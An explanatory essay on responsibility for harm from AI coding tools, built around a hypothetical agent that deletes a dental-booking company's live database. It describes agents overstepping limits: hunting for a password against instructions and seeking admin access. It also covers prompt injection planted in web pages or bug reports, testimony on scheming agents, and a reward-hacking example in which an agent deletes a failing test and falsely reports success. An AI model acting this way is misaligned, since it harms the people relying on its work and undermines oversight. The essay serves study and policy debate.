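# Who is responsible for harm from AI coding tools: human misuse, machine error and autonomous action

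## The people behind an AI coding tool and the kinds of harm it can do

AI coding tools write or change software. The simplest ones complete a line of code as a programmer types. The most capable are agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using a command line, a browser or a database, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. These tools have produced insecure code, deleted data and helped people break into computers, and people disagree about who is responsible. Some trace the harm to the people who use the tools. Others expect more of it to come from actions nobody asked for as the systems grow more capable. A third group would hold the companies that build the systems responsible in either case.

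In a hypothetical case, a programmer at a company that runs appointment bookings for dental clinics asks an agent to repair the test environment, a copy of the booking system where mistakes don't affect customers. The agent reads an error message, concludes that the test database is corrupt, and issues a command to delete and rebuild it. But the password it uses is for the live database, so the command deletes the appointments of four hundred clinics. The latest backup is eleven days old. Agents have deleted real companies' live data in similar ways.

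Five parties were involved in the deletion. The programmer who gave the agent its task is the *user*. The booking company is the *operator*, because it deployed the agent and gave it access to systems and passwords. The company bought the agent from a software firm, which built the product on a language model that a different company, the *developer*, had built and trained. The live database ran on the machines of a cloud company, the infrastructure provider, whose interface accepted the order to delete without requiring a second confirmation. The clinics and their patients are outside this chain, since they chose none of these products and have probably never heard of most of them.

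The difference between the agent product and the model is easy to miss. A language model produces text, some of which is instructions to use tools. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, either carries out those instructions or blocks them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the agent software as a separate contributing cause because it receives and accepts the model's recommendation and activates the tools. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) likewise treats the harness as the layer that governs how a coding agent behaves. Saying "The AI deleted the database" therefore obscures the fact that one company's model wrote the command and another company's harness ran it. If the harness had blocked database deletions, the same model would not have harmed the clinics.

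One person or company can fill several of these roles. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority describes a similar chain in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), running from model developers through platform, tool and system providers to the deploying organisation and its end users, and notes that the roles overlap. A freelance programmer who runs an agent on her own server is both user and operator. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that OpenAI makes both the model and the harness of its ChatGPT Agent. Most of the 30 agents in their index, which they compiled from public documents, are instead built by one company on another's model, usually OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Businesses configure their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze, for instance. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will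 use these agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that this layering leaves no single entity with clear responsibility. But their evidence is about who controls each part and who can see it, so several parties may still have a duty.

### What a person sees before something happens

How much the programmer contributed to the deletion depends partly on what was on the screen beforehand. With line completion, a programmer sees a few words of grey text and either accepts them or keeps typing. Even accepted code does nothing until somebody runs it. An interactive agent runs commands itself while a person watches and approves some or all of them. An unattended agent works through the whole task, and the person sees the result at the end. Ryan Salva of Google, who earlier led the team that developed the coding tool Copilot at GitHub, described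 this change in *Is AI Making Coders Obsolete?* in Communications of the ACM. He said that a programmer who directs changes by prompt is still at the laptop watching them, whereas one who uses autonomous agents may only come back later to inspect the output.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into six levels by what the tool can do without permission and what a person must still approve.

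| Level | What the tool does | What a person approves | What a flaw can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
| 1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project | The adopted fragment |
| 2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes, side by side with the old text | The project's code, after acceptance |
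| 3, tool-using agent | Runs commands, tests and installations | Individual commands or risky steps | The programmer's machine and connected services |
| 4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits changes | The finished result | Shared systems and live services |
| 5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance work on its own | The governing policy, and exceptions to it | Anything the policy allows |

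Jha and colleagues single out two of these steps as important for security. At level 3 the tool starts executing actions instead of only proposing them, and at level 4 the person stops approving each one. If the booking company's agent had worked at level 2, the programmer would have seen the deletion in a proposed script. At level 3 the programmer might have been asked whether to run it. At level 4 the programmer finds out about it when the clinics start to phone.

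The levels describe ways of using a tool, so the same agent can run at level 2 in the afternoon and level 4 overnight. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision developers can make separately from capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every action. This bears on responsibility because the user, the operator or the firm that set the default chose the level of autonomy.

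Approval also means less in practice than it appears to in a table. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. Deleting a database to repair a test environment is a decision about how to do the work. When the agent does ask for permission, users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests probably concern safe commands, so the figure does not by itself prove that users are inattentive. Anthropic nonetheless took it as a sign of habit, and in August 2026 it made an automated check the default on several of its plans. The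 check allows safe commands and blocks risky ones, which moves the decision about whether a command may run from the user to the company that built the check.

### Deliberate misuse, careless use and unrequested action

Small changes to the dental case turn it into quite different kinds of wrong.

*Deliberate misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. For example, the programmer might know he is about to lose his job and tell the agent to wipe the live database and make the damage look like a failed repair.

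*Careless use* is harm that nobody intends and that reasonable care by the user or operator would have prevented. Suppose the company has copied the live database's password into the test environment's settings, and the programmer tells the agent to delete the database and start over without checking which database those settings point to. The agent uses that password and deletes the live database.

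*Unrequested action* is a harmful step the system takes that no person asked for or approved. Suppose the company stores its passwords separately and the programmer has told the agent to stay inside the test environment. The agent gets a permission error, searches the machine, finds a live password in an unrelated folder and uses it.

A command that destroys records has the same effect whether a person misused the tool, the tool made an error or it acted on its own. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs more than the command, including the instructions, the settings and a record of what the person saw.

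An agent's unrequested actions can be mistakes or breaches of its authority. IMDA separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date or producing flawed code, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. An agent that confuses two database names has made an error, while one that goes looking for a password has exceeded its authority. Anthropic describes an internal case of the second kind. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control before the automated check stopped it.

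Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, cut the field differently, by the intent of the operator. They use that word for whoever deploys the agent and holds the account with the model's vendor, so the booking company counts and a separate user has no place of their own. A malicious operator deploys an agent in order to do harm, and these cases they sort by target: computer systems, individuals, groups of people, shared resources, other AI systems. A benign operator does not seek the harm, and here they sort by where the failure came from:

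- *The agent.* A business tells its agent to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages turn out to work, and the agent escalates to harassing customers.
- *The operator.* A badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another firm's service and slows it down for everyone else.
- *The environment.* A browsing agent comes across an instruction that somebody planted in a web page, and begins sending data to the attacker.

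Agent-side failures correspond roughly to unrequested actions, and operator-side failures to careless use. Planted instructions are harder to classify. They count as unintentional harm under this scheme because the operator meant no harm, even though the attacker did. Chocron and colleagues treat the outside attacker as the proximate cause, while the operator's account remains responsible for the session. In the dental case, a stranger could file a bug report with a hidden order to delete the live database, which the agent would read during the repair. That would be deliberate misuse by someone who is neither user nor operator. It would also be careless use if the company had let an agent with live passwords read messages from strangers.

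Overlap of this kind is common because an agent can do serious damage only with access to something valuable, and that access usually goes back to a person's decision or oversight. In the first account of the case, nobody asked the agent to delete the live database, but somebody had left its password where the agent could find it. Even in the version where the company kept its passwords separately, one was still in a folder the agent could open.

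Figures from Anthropic show the same thing in actual use. The company re-examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, at a severity comparable to deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among sessions under the automated check. A model graded these flagged sessions, and the article reporting the results argues for the automated check, so the figures don't give a rate for ordinary use. The cases in the 6.3% are hard to classify because the users had not asked for the harm but did have a chance to refuse it. Such a case is careless use if clicking without reading counts as approval, and an unrequested action if it doesn't. People who disagree on that question will report different trends when they count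 incidents from the same records.

### Causing a harm, deserving blame and owing damages

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI switch between them. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses military teams of humans and AI, summarises how the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI distinguishes three of them. Causal responsibility is about what event made another event happen. Moral responsibility is about who is answerable for that event, which for a harm means who deserves blame. Legal responsibility is about who is, or will be, liable.

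*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) offers a test for the causal sense of responsibility, drawing its version of these distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the dental case, one such set contains the model's command, the harness that ran it, the accessible live password and the interface that accepted a deletion order without confirmation. Together these were enough to destroy the records, but if any one had been missing, the rest would not have been enough. Each is therefore a cause, though a cause need not be the only one or the most important. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks whether the fault in one of its cases lies with the agent that carried out a request, the framework developers who gave it unrestricted use of a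 command line, or the model provider whose training left it susceptible. In the causal sense, all of them can be responsible.

Blame requires more than causing harm. The cloud company's interface was a cause, but it executed a valid order from a customer's account, and few people would condemn the company for that. Moral responsibility ordinarily requires some knowledge of what one is doing and some control over it. Porter and colleagues hold that present AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they are not voluntary actors and cannot choose to act differently. No legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, so an agent cannot be liable either. A company can be liable and, on the prevailing philosophical view, can also be blameworthy.

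Legal responsibility can exist without the other two. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for harm it did not contribute to causing, as it does an employer for an employee. Porter and colleagues list causation among the conditions of liability, but the two accounts may be largely compatible, because the employee did cause the harm and the law makes the employer answer for the employee. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives similar examples of moral responsibility: a captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent is responsible for how a child behaves.

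Suppose the booking company had promised in its contract to keep the clinics' records safe and to pay if it lost them. In the version where the agent hunted down a password against instructions, the company tells the clinics that the machine did it. As a causal claim this is true, or true enough, because no person chose the deletion or knew it was coming. That explains how the company broke its promise, but the company is still bound by it, and the agent has no money and cannot be a defendant. The employer may owe damages even though the programmer deserves no blame. How much it owes, and whether it can recover the money from the software firm or the developer, depends on statutes and contract terms. In the careless version, the programmer deserves much of the blame but may never pay the clinics anything.

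The dispute over AI coding tools mixes two questions that this example separates: where harm starts, and who should answer for it. The first is a question of evidence: how many incidents begin with someone's intention, someone's oversight or a step the system took unasked, and how those shares change as the systems improve. The second is a question of law and of fairness, which depends on who could have prevented the harm and how easily. Someone may believe that agents increasingly take steps nobody asked for and still want operators to pay, because operators chose to deploy them. IMDA takes a similar position: it counts actions beyond an agent's authority among the risks, and it holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Someone else may believe that nearly all harm begins with people and still want developers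 to pay, because a developer can correct in one place a weakness that thousands of operators would have to guard against separately. Chocron and colleagues distinguish operators who mean harm from those who do not, but they say explicitly that this distinction leaves open whether the operator ultimately bears responsibility.

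## The view that AI tools amplify people, so harm comes from people

Many programmers trace the harm from AI coding tools to whoever was using them. Their argument has four steps.

1. The tool has no project of its own. It works on a task because a user set the task, and the purpose behind the task is the user's.
2. The tool multiplies what its user can get done.
3. It multiplies skill, carelessness and malice alike. A good programmer produces more good software, a sloppy one leaves more holes, and a thief breaks into more computers.
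4. So harm done with these tools starts with people, and the remedy lies with people: better training and supervision, tighter control of passwords, and punishment for those who mean harm.

Two versions of the dental case fit this view well. In the first, the programmer tells the agent to wipe the live database, which he could have done by hand, so the agent only saves him time. In the second, he never checks which database the settings point to, and he could have made the same mistake with an ordinary script. In both versions, the harm would not have happened without the programmer's fault.

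*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), by an experienced programmer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, gives everyday evidence for this view. After several months of using agents, the author reported, "I intervened, corrected and steered all the time." When a build (the process that turns source code into a working program) ran out of memory, for example, the agent raised the memory limit without looking for the cause. A novice might have accepted that fix and left the real fault for colleagues to find. The author's more than twenty years of experience mattered most for problems that emerge slowly, such as duplicated code, which works at first but makes the software harder to change later. By this account, the tool can also amplify an employer's carelessness. The author warned that companies that press programmers to deliver faster "because you now have AI" are more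 exposed, since people under pressure cut corners.

Those agents date from March 2025, and current ones work much longer without correction, but people still set the direction. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied in 2026, people made most of the decisions about what to do but few of the decisions about how to do it.

Programmers make a blunter version of the argument when an agent deletes a company's data. They ask why one command could erase the live database, and why the agent had a password that allowed it. If the agent hadn't issued the command, they say, somebody else eventually would have. This is a good argument, but it has little to do with amplification. An amplifier is predictable, because it makes its input bigger. These programmers are complaining that the tool is erratic, that programmers know it, and that anyone who puts such a tool next to a dangerous command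 should answer for the result. Their argument could hold even if the third step were false.

*AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports that Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, was asked at a Reuters conference in New York in December 2026 whether AI companies should pay for damage done with their systems. He compared this to asking whether computer manufacturers should be liable when someone uses their devices to cause harm. He called it "a good question" and did not settle it. Carol Tomé, chief executive of the logistics company UPS, accepted that companies like hers bear some responsibility, saying she would feel "very responsible" if something happened to the data UPS holds. Steve Cahillane of the food company Kraft Heinz wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from model creators, although he was unsure who should pay for attacks.

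### How much the tools multiply

The second step is an empirical claim. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested it in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper on more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. They combined public records of what the programmers did with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and studied three kinds of tool: line completion, interactive agents and unattended agents.

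People tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tools' benefits. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a programmer who never adopted the tool and who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They went back a year because many of today's apparent non-adopters may be using AI privately. They then compared how far each person's weekly output moved from that person's earlier average. Their preferred estimates come from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting has passed.

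The main measure is the commit, a saved bundle of related changes. Line completion raised weekly commits by 36% and interactive agents raised them by 109%. Unattended agents' own commits added another 34%. The study's headline gains of 40%, 140% and 180% for successive generations of tools are rounded running totals of these figures.

The gains are smaller for finished software than for written code. A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version that others can use. "Projects" is the number of separate code repositories a programmer works on.

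| Weekly output | Line completion | Interactive agents | Unattended agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | about +30% |

The fall from 180% to 30% is slightly exaggerated because unattended agents, which cannot publish a release themselves, contribute only to the first number. Without them, the fall is from about 140% to 30%, which is still large.

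Demirer and colleagues tested whether the gains came from people who were about to work harder anyway by running the same comparison on two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, had a lasting effect of about 23%. Even if all of Docker's effect came from busier programmers, most of the 109% effect for interactive agents would remain.

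The study supports the second step of the argument, at least for the quantity of code, but two of its results count against the third. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of programmers and by 62% among the most active. Activity isn't skill, but the multiplier does differ from person to person. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30 million commits and found that some people also take up the tools much faster than others, which could widen gaps in skill and income.

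The other result concerns people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. Their gain held roughly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to better models, and much less to users learning the tool, so Anthropic increased how much the tool amplified the same people. If AI tools amplify malice in the same way, a developer's decision to release a model helps determine how much damage a malicious user can do.

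### Why more AI effort meets a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with the *weak-link hypothesis*, the idea that a chain of work moves only as fast as its slowest necessary step. Someone has to review code, fit it into the project and decide that it is ready. If AI speeds up the writing but people do the rest at their old pace, most of the extra code waits at those steps.

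How much it has to wait depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and near 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next.

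A standard formula in economics turns the elasticity into output. It raises each input to the power (0.25 − 1)/0.25, which is −3, adds them according to their shares, and then undoes the power. With A for AI effort and H for human effort, and with equal shares assumed for illustration:

Y = (0.5A^-3 + 0.5H^-3)^(-1/3)

Let AI effort A and human effort H both start at 1, so that output Y is also 1. Doubling A turns A^-3 into 1/8. The bracket becomes 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and Y rises to about 1.21, a gain of 21%. Quadrupling A instead gives a gain of 25%. As A grows without limit, the first term vanishes, the bracket falls to 0.5, and Y approaches about 1.26, so more AI effort alone can't raise output by more than 26%. At that limit, output is 1.26 times H, and only more human effort can raise it.

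The ceiling depends heavily on the shares. In the version that best fits the data, work arriving from the previous stage has a share of 0.75 and human effort has 0.25, which puts the ceiling for a single stage at 59%. But in this model code passes through five further stages before release, and each reduces the gain. After all five, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, close to the 10% observed for line completion. The figure for interactive agents is higher, at 20%, probably because they also help people with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

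This does not prove that people remain indispensable, though supporters of the amplification view could read it that way. Demirer and colleagues fitted the 0.25 to the line-completion data alone, assumed the same value at every stage, and call their model highly stylised. They also assumed a need for people, because in the model AI output that nobody reviews contributes nothing unless the stage is fully automated. The measured shrinkage is real, but it shows where people were slowing the work down between 2022 and early 2026. Demirer and colleagues observe that the bottleneck moves toward the later stages as the tools improve.

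More importantly for a dispute about responsibility, the study measures software, not harm. Its evidence about quality is only indirect and comes from how much people use new apps. New apps on Apple's store rose to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, from between 30,000 and 50,000 before the surge, while total use of each month's new apps stayed roughly flat. Many things must go right for a release, while a deletion needs only one command, which takes effect whether or not anyone has reviewed it. Reviewers might catch faulty code before it does damage, if they can keep up.

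An attacker may not face a software team's bottlenecks. Someone who wants to break into one badly defended company doesn't need a colleague's approval or satisfied customers, and the program has to work only once. If AI effort can replace the attacker's own effort, increasing it raises output much more. With an elasticity of 2 (an illustration, not an estimate) instead of 0.25, and equal shares as before, doubling A raises output by 46%, a hundredfold increase in A multiplies output by about 30, and there is no ceiling. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much of an AI-assisted attack is still the attacker's own work, and that can't be determined from GitHub productivity data.

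### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader account of why people stay in charge. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects depend on institutions as much as on the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word is not meant to play down AI's importance.

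They argue that new methods, products built on those methods, and the use of those products advance at different speeds. Their example is electric motors, which brought factory owners little benefit for almost forty years after Edison's first power station. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. On this account, companies likewise have to rearrange their work around a better AI model before they see much benefit from it.

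In a separate argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing and want to stop it from turning into power. In the dental case, being able to write a deletion command was capability and having the live password was power, and people decide where passwords are kept.

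In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They treat alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, as one defence among many. The most neglected defence, in their view, is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

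Coding tools challenge the claim about pace. Claude Code appeared in early 2025, and about a year later it was signing or writing more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub, which Demirer and colleagues consider an undercount. That is much faster than a forty-year timescale. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor could still describe AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, but that description does not fit a 180% rise in commits. The 30% rise in releases fits their account better, because it suggests that people adopt a tool quickly but take longer to reorganise work around it.

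In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that slow adoption by organisations gives no protection against deliberate misuse, because attackers need not wait for it. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs that automatically hunt for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same programs plus better access to the systems under test, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, recalling that fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading shopping sites. They also admit that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended today.

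Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that essay in reply to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their account of slow economic change but objects that AI brings risks even its developers do not foresee, so a government may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that limits on release restrict people who are "not directly responsible for the harms in question", namely companies whose tools somebody else could misuse. They also argue that such limits would soon lose their effect, because openly available models trail the best ones by only months.

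This view implies that defenses should be placed where harm would occur. AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property* gives phishing as an example. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, whereas the model often lacks the context needed to determine what its text is for. The argument is strong for misuse, because a request to find a flaw in a login page may come from the site's owner or from an attacker. It is weaker when nobody intends harm, because deleting a live database during a test repair is a mistake regardless of who asked for the repair.

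### From "people are needed" to "people alone are responsible"

The fourth step of the amplification argument depends on the vague word "people". In arguments about blame, it usually means the people who use the tools, but it also covers the engineers who trained the model, the managers who chose its release date, and the staff who decided that the harness would run deletion commands without confirmation. Someone can accept that all harm starts with people and still hold the developer responsible for some of it. The conclusion that users alone are responsible requires the further premise that nobody earlier in the chain did anything wrong.

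The programmer was one cause of the deletion, but there were others, so the programmer's role does not establish that premise. Fault can be shared even when one party acted with malice. For example, a locksmith who fits a lock that any key would open has done bad work, even though a burglar who gets past it is guilty of burglary.

Comparisons with ordinary tools support this view in some cases and undermine it in others. Guns are the favourite example. When a man aims a gun at someone and fires, the gun has done what he wanted, and it seems natural to blame him. When a gun goes off because its owner dropped it, people ask whether the manufacturer is at fault. Similarly, a driver answers for speeding and a car manufacturer for brakes that fail. The maker escapes blame when the tool worked properly and a person chose the harmful use. An agent that wipes a database on a saboteur's orders resembles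 the aimed gun. An agent that goes looking for a password after its user told it to stay in the test environment resembles the dropped gun or the failed brakes, so the comparison then supports the other side.

Vahdat's comparison with computers fits better than the one with guns in one respect, since a computer is a general machine that its maker cannot restrict to good purposes. But a computer manufacturer has little to do with a machine after selling it, whereas many AI companies run the model on their own servers every time a customer uses it, and can refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic's automated check on Claude Code's commands is this kind of control, and it operates at the moment when harm might occur. The comparison therefore suits a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately much better than one that its developer supplies as a service.

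A middle position also has a historical precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. Under that rule, someone who supplies a dangerous means is responsible only if they know what it is for. An AI company seldom knows what a particular user intends. But it may well know from its own tests that its agent sometimes goes beyond its instructions, and that knowledge is more relevant to accidents.

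The normal-technology position doesn't excuse companies from responsibility either. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Austin ML Journal Club's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, repeats their contrast between social media and two other technologies, aviation and self-driving cars. Markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars because it is clear who caused a harm and who is liable for it. Treating AI like other normal technologies would mean holding its makers responsible in a similar way. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay regardless of fault, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful, but people who are harmed could still try to show that a company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

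The version of the dental case in which everybody took care is the hardest one for the amplification argument. An amplifier needs an input, and when the agent searches for and finds a password against its instructions, it is hard to name the carelessness or malice that the tool multiplied. A defender can reply that somebody left the password where the agent could find it. Sometimes that reply is fair, since operators can be expected to know that agents search the machines they run on. But if every harm counts as proof that someone was careless, the claim that harm comes from careless people can no longer be wrong, and readers learn nothing from it about what the tools do. To keep the claim testable, its supporters have to say beforehand what reasonable care consists of, then check whether harm still happens when users and operators have taken it.

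## The view that growing capability shifts harm toward the systems themselves

Agents still rarely search for passwords against their instructions, but some researchers expect cases like this to make up a growing part of the harm from AI coding tools. As the tools improve, agents take on longer tasks, so one that could once only explain an error message can now carry out the whole database repair. Programmers have no more time to check this work than before, so each command gets less attention. A more capable agent also finds more ways to finish the job, including some that the programmer never thought of and so never ruled out. Most of these are harmless, but a few, such as using a live password from an unrelated folder, do damage.

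This argument is about the share of harm that starts with the system. That share can rise without people becoming kinder or more careful, and even if deliberate misuse grows, as long as unrequested actions grow faster. The number of harms that start with the system can also go up while their share falls.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that as AI becomes more powerful, "the stakes of misalignment and loss of control will rise", while people's ability to prevent misalignment seems likely to decline (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned that misaligned agents could learn to hide their goals and become "competent schemers". Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures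 what AI models can do, told the senators that agents act so fast and in such volume that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

OpenAI has conceded part of this argument. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems.

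Some people who hold this view expect much worse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027, and METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks the resulting systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Many premises of these forecasts are contested, as the article points out, but the argument about harm from coding tools, such as deleted databases, doesn't depend on them.

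### What a time horizon measures

The best-known evidence that tasks are getting longer is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

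GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows roughly tenfold in a year.

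Time horizon estimates for individual models are uncertain. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few tasks left for finding its upper limit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already acknowledged in January that the set contained few tasks the latest models could not do.

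The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The true doubling time could still be different if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

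A 27-hour horizon means that a programmer could hand over more than three days' work of this kind and have an even chance of getting it back finished. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the agent itself would typically work for well under 27 hours. A longer horizon is evidence that people can delegate more, but not that agents behave badly, because METR's curve would look the same if every model on it had scrupulously followed its instructions.

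METR's time horizon can't show whether an agent behaves well either. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites differences from real work that METR's own paper lists. Two of them matter here, which are that a computer scores the tasks and that very few tasks punish mistakes. An agent could destroy something that doesn't affect its score and still pass. METR does check for one kind of misconduct, since its staff review suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores.

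### What people actually hand over

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests greatly overstate the length of tasks that agents can complete in real offices. Using company data, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's tests, agents had reached the same success rate on four-hour tasks by early 2026.

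But companies delegate longer work anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They failed at more than half, and even work that looks finished can need a lot of human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The low success rates partly weaken the capability argument, because people have to stay involved with an agent that often fails. They also lend it some support, because an agent that gets stuck is probably more likely to try another way to get access. In the dental case, the agent started searching for a password after a permission error.

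Other OpenAI figures show how little attention researchers can give each agent. The Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The work agents did each day per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

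At the later rate, each researcher's agents work a combined total of about 46 hours a day. Someone who spent an eight-hour day only watching them would have about ten minutes for each hour of their work, compared with two hours at the earlier rate. OpenAI's researchers use agents far more heavily than most programmers, so these numbers at best show what may later be true of other programmers, but they support the claim about attention better than any time horizon can.

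### Reward hacking

Longer tasks and less supervision matter mainly because agents don't always do what people intend. One reason they don't is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose one training task involves software that sells train tickets. Children under twelve should pay half price, but the software also gives the discount to twelve-year-olds.

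1. The software comes with 20 tests, small programs that check whether it gives the right answers. The test for twelve-year-olds fails and the other 19 pass. The scoring program awards a point if no test fails.
2. In one attempt, the agent rewrites the price calculation and breaks two other tests. It gets no point.
3. In another attempt, the agent deletes the failing test. All 19 remaining tests pass, so it gets the point.
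4. Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely, although the price is still wrong. The score can't tell a deleted test from a repaired program.
5. Months later a programmer at a real railway asks the agent to make the tests pass. It deletes the one that fails and reports that they all pass, and the railway goes on undercharging for twelve-year-olds.

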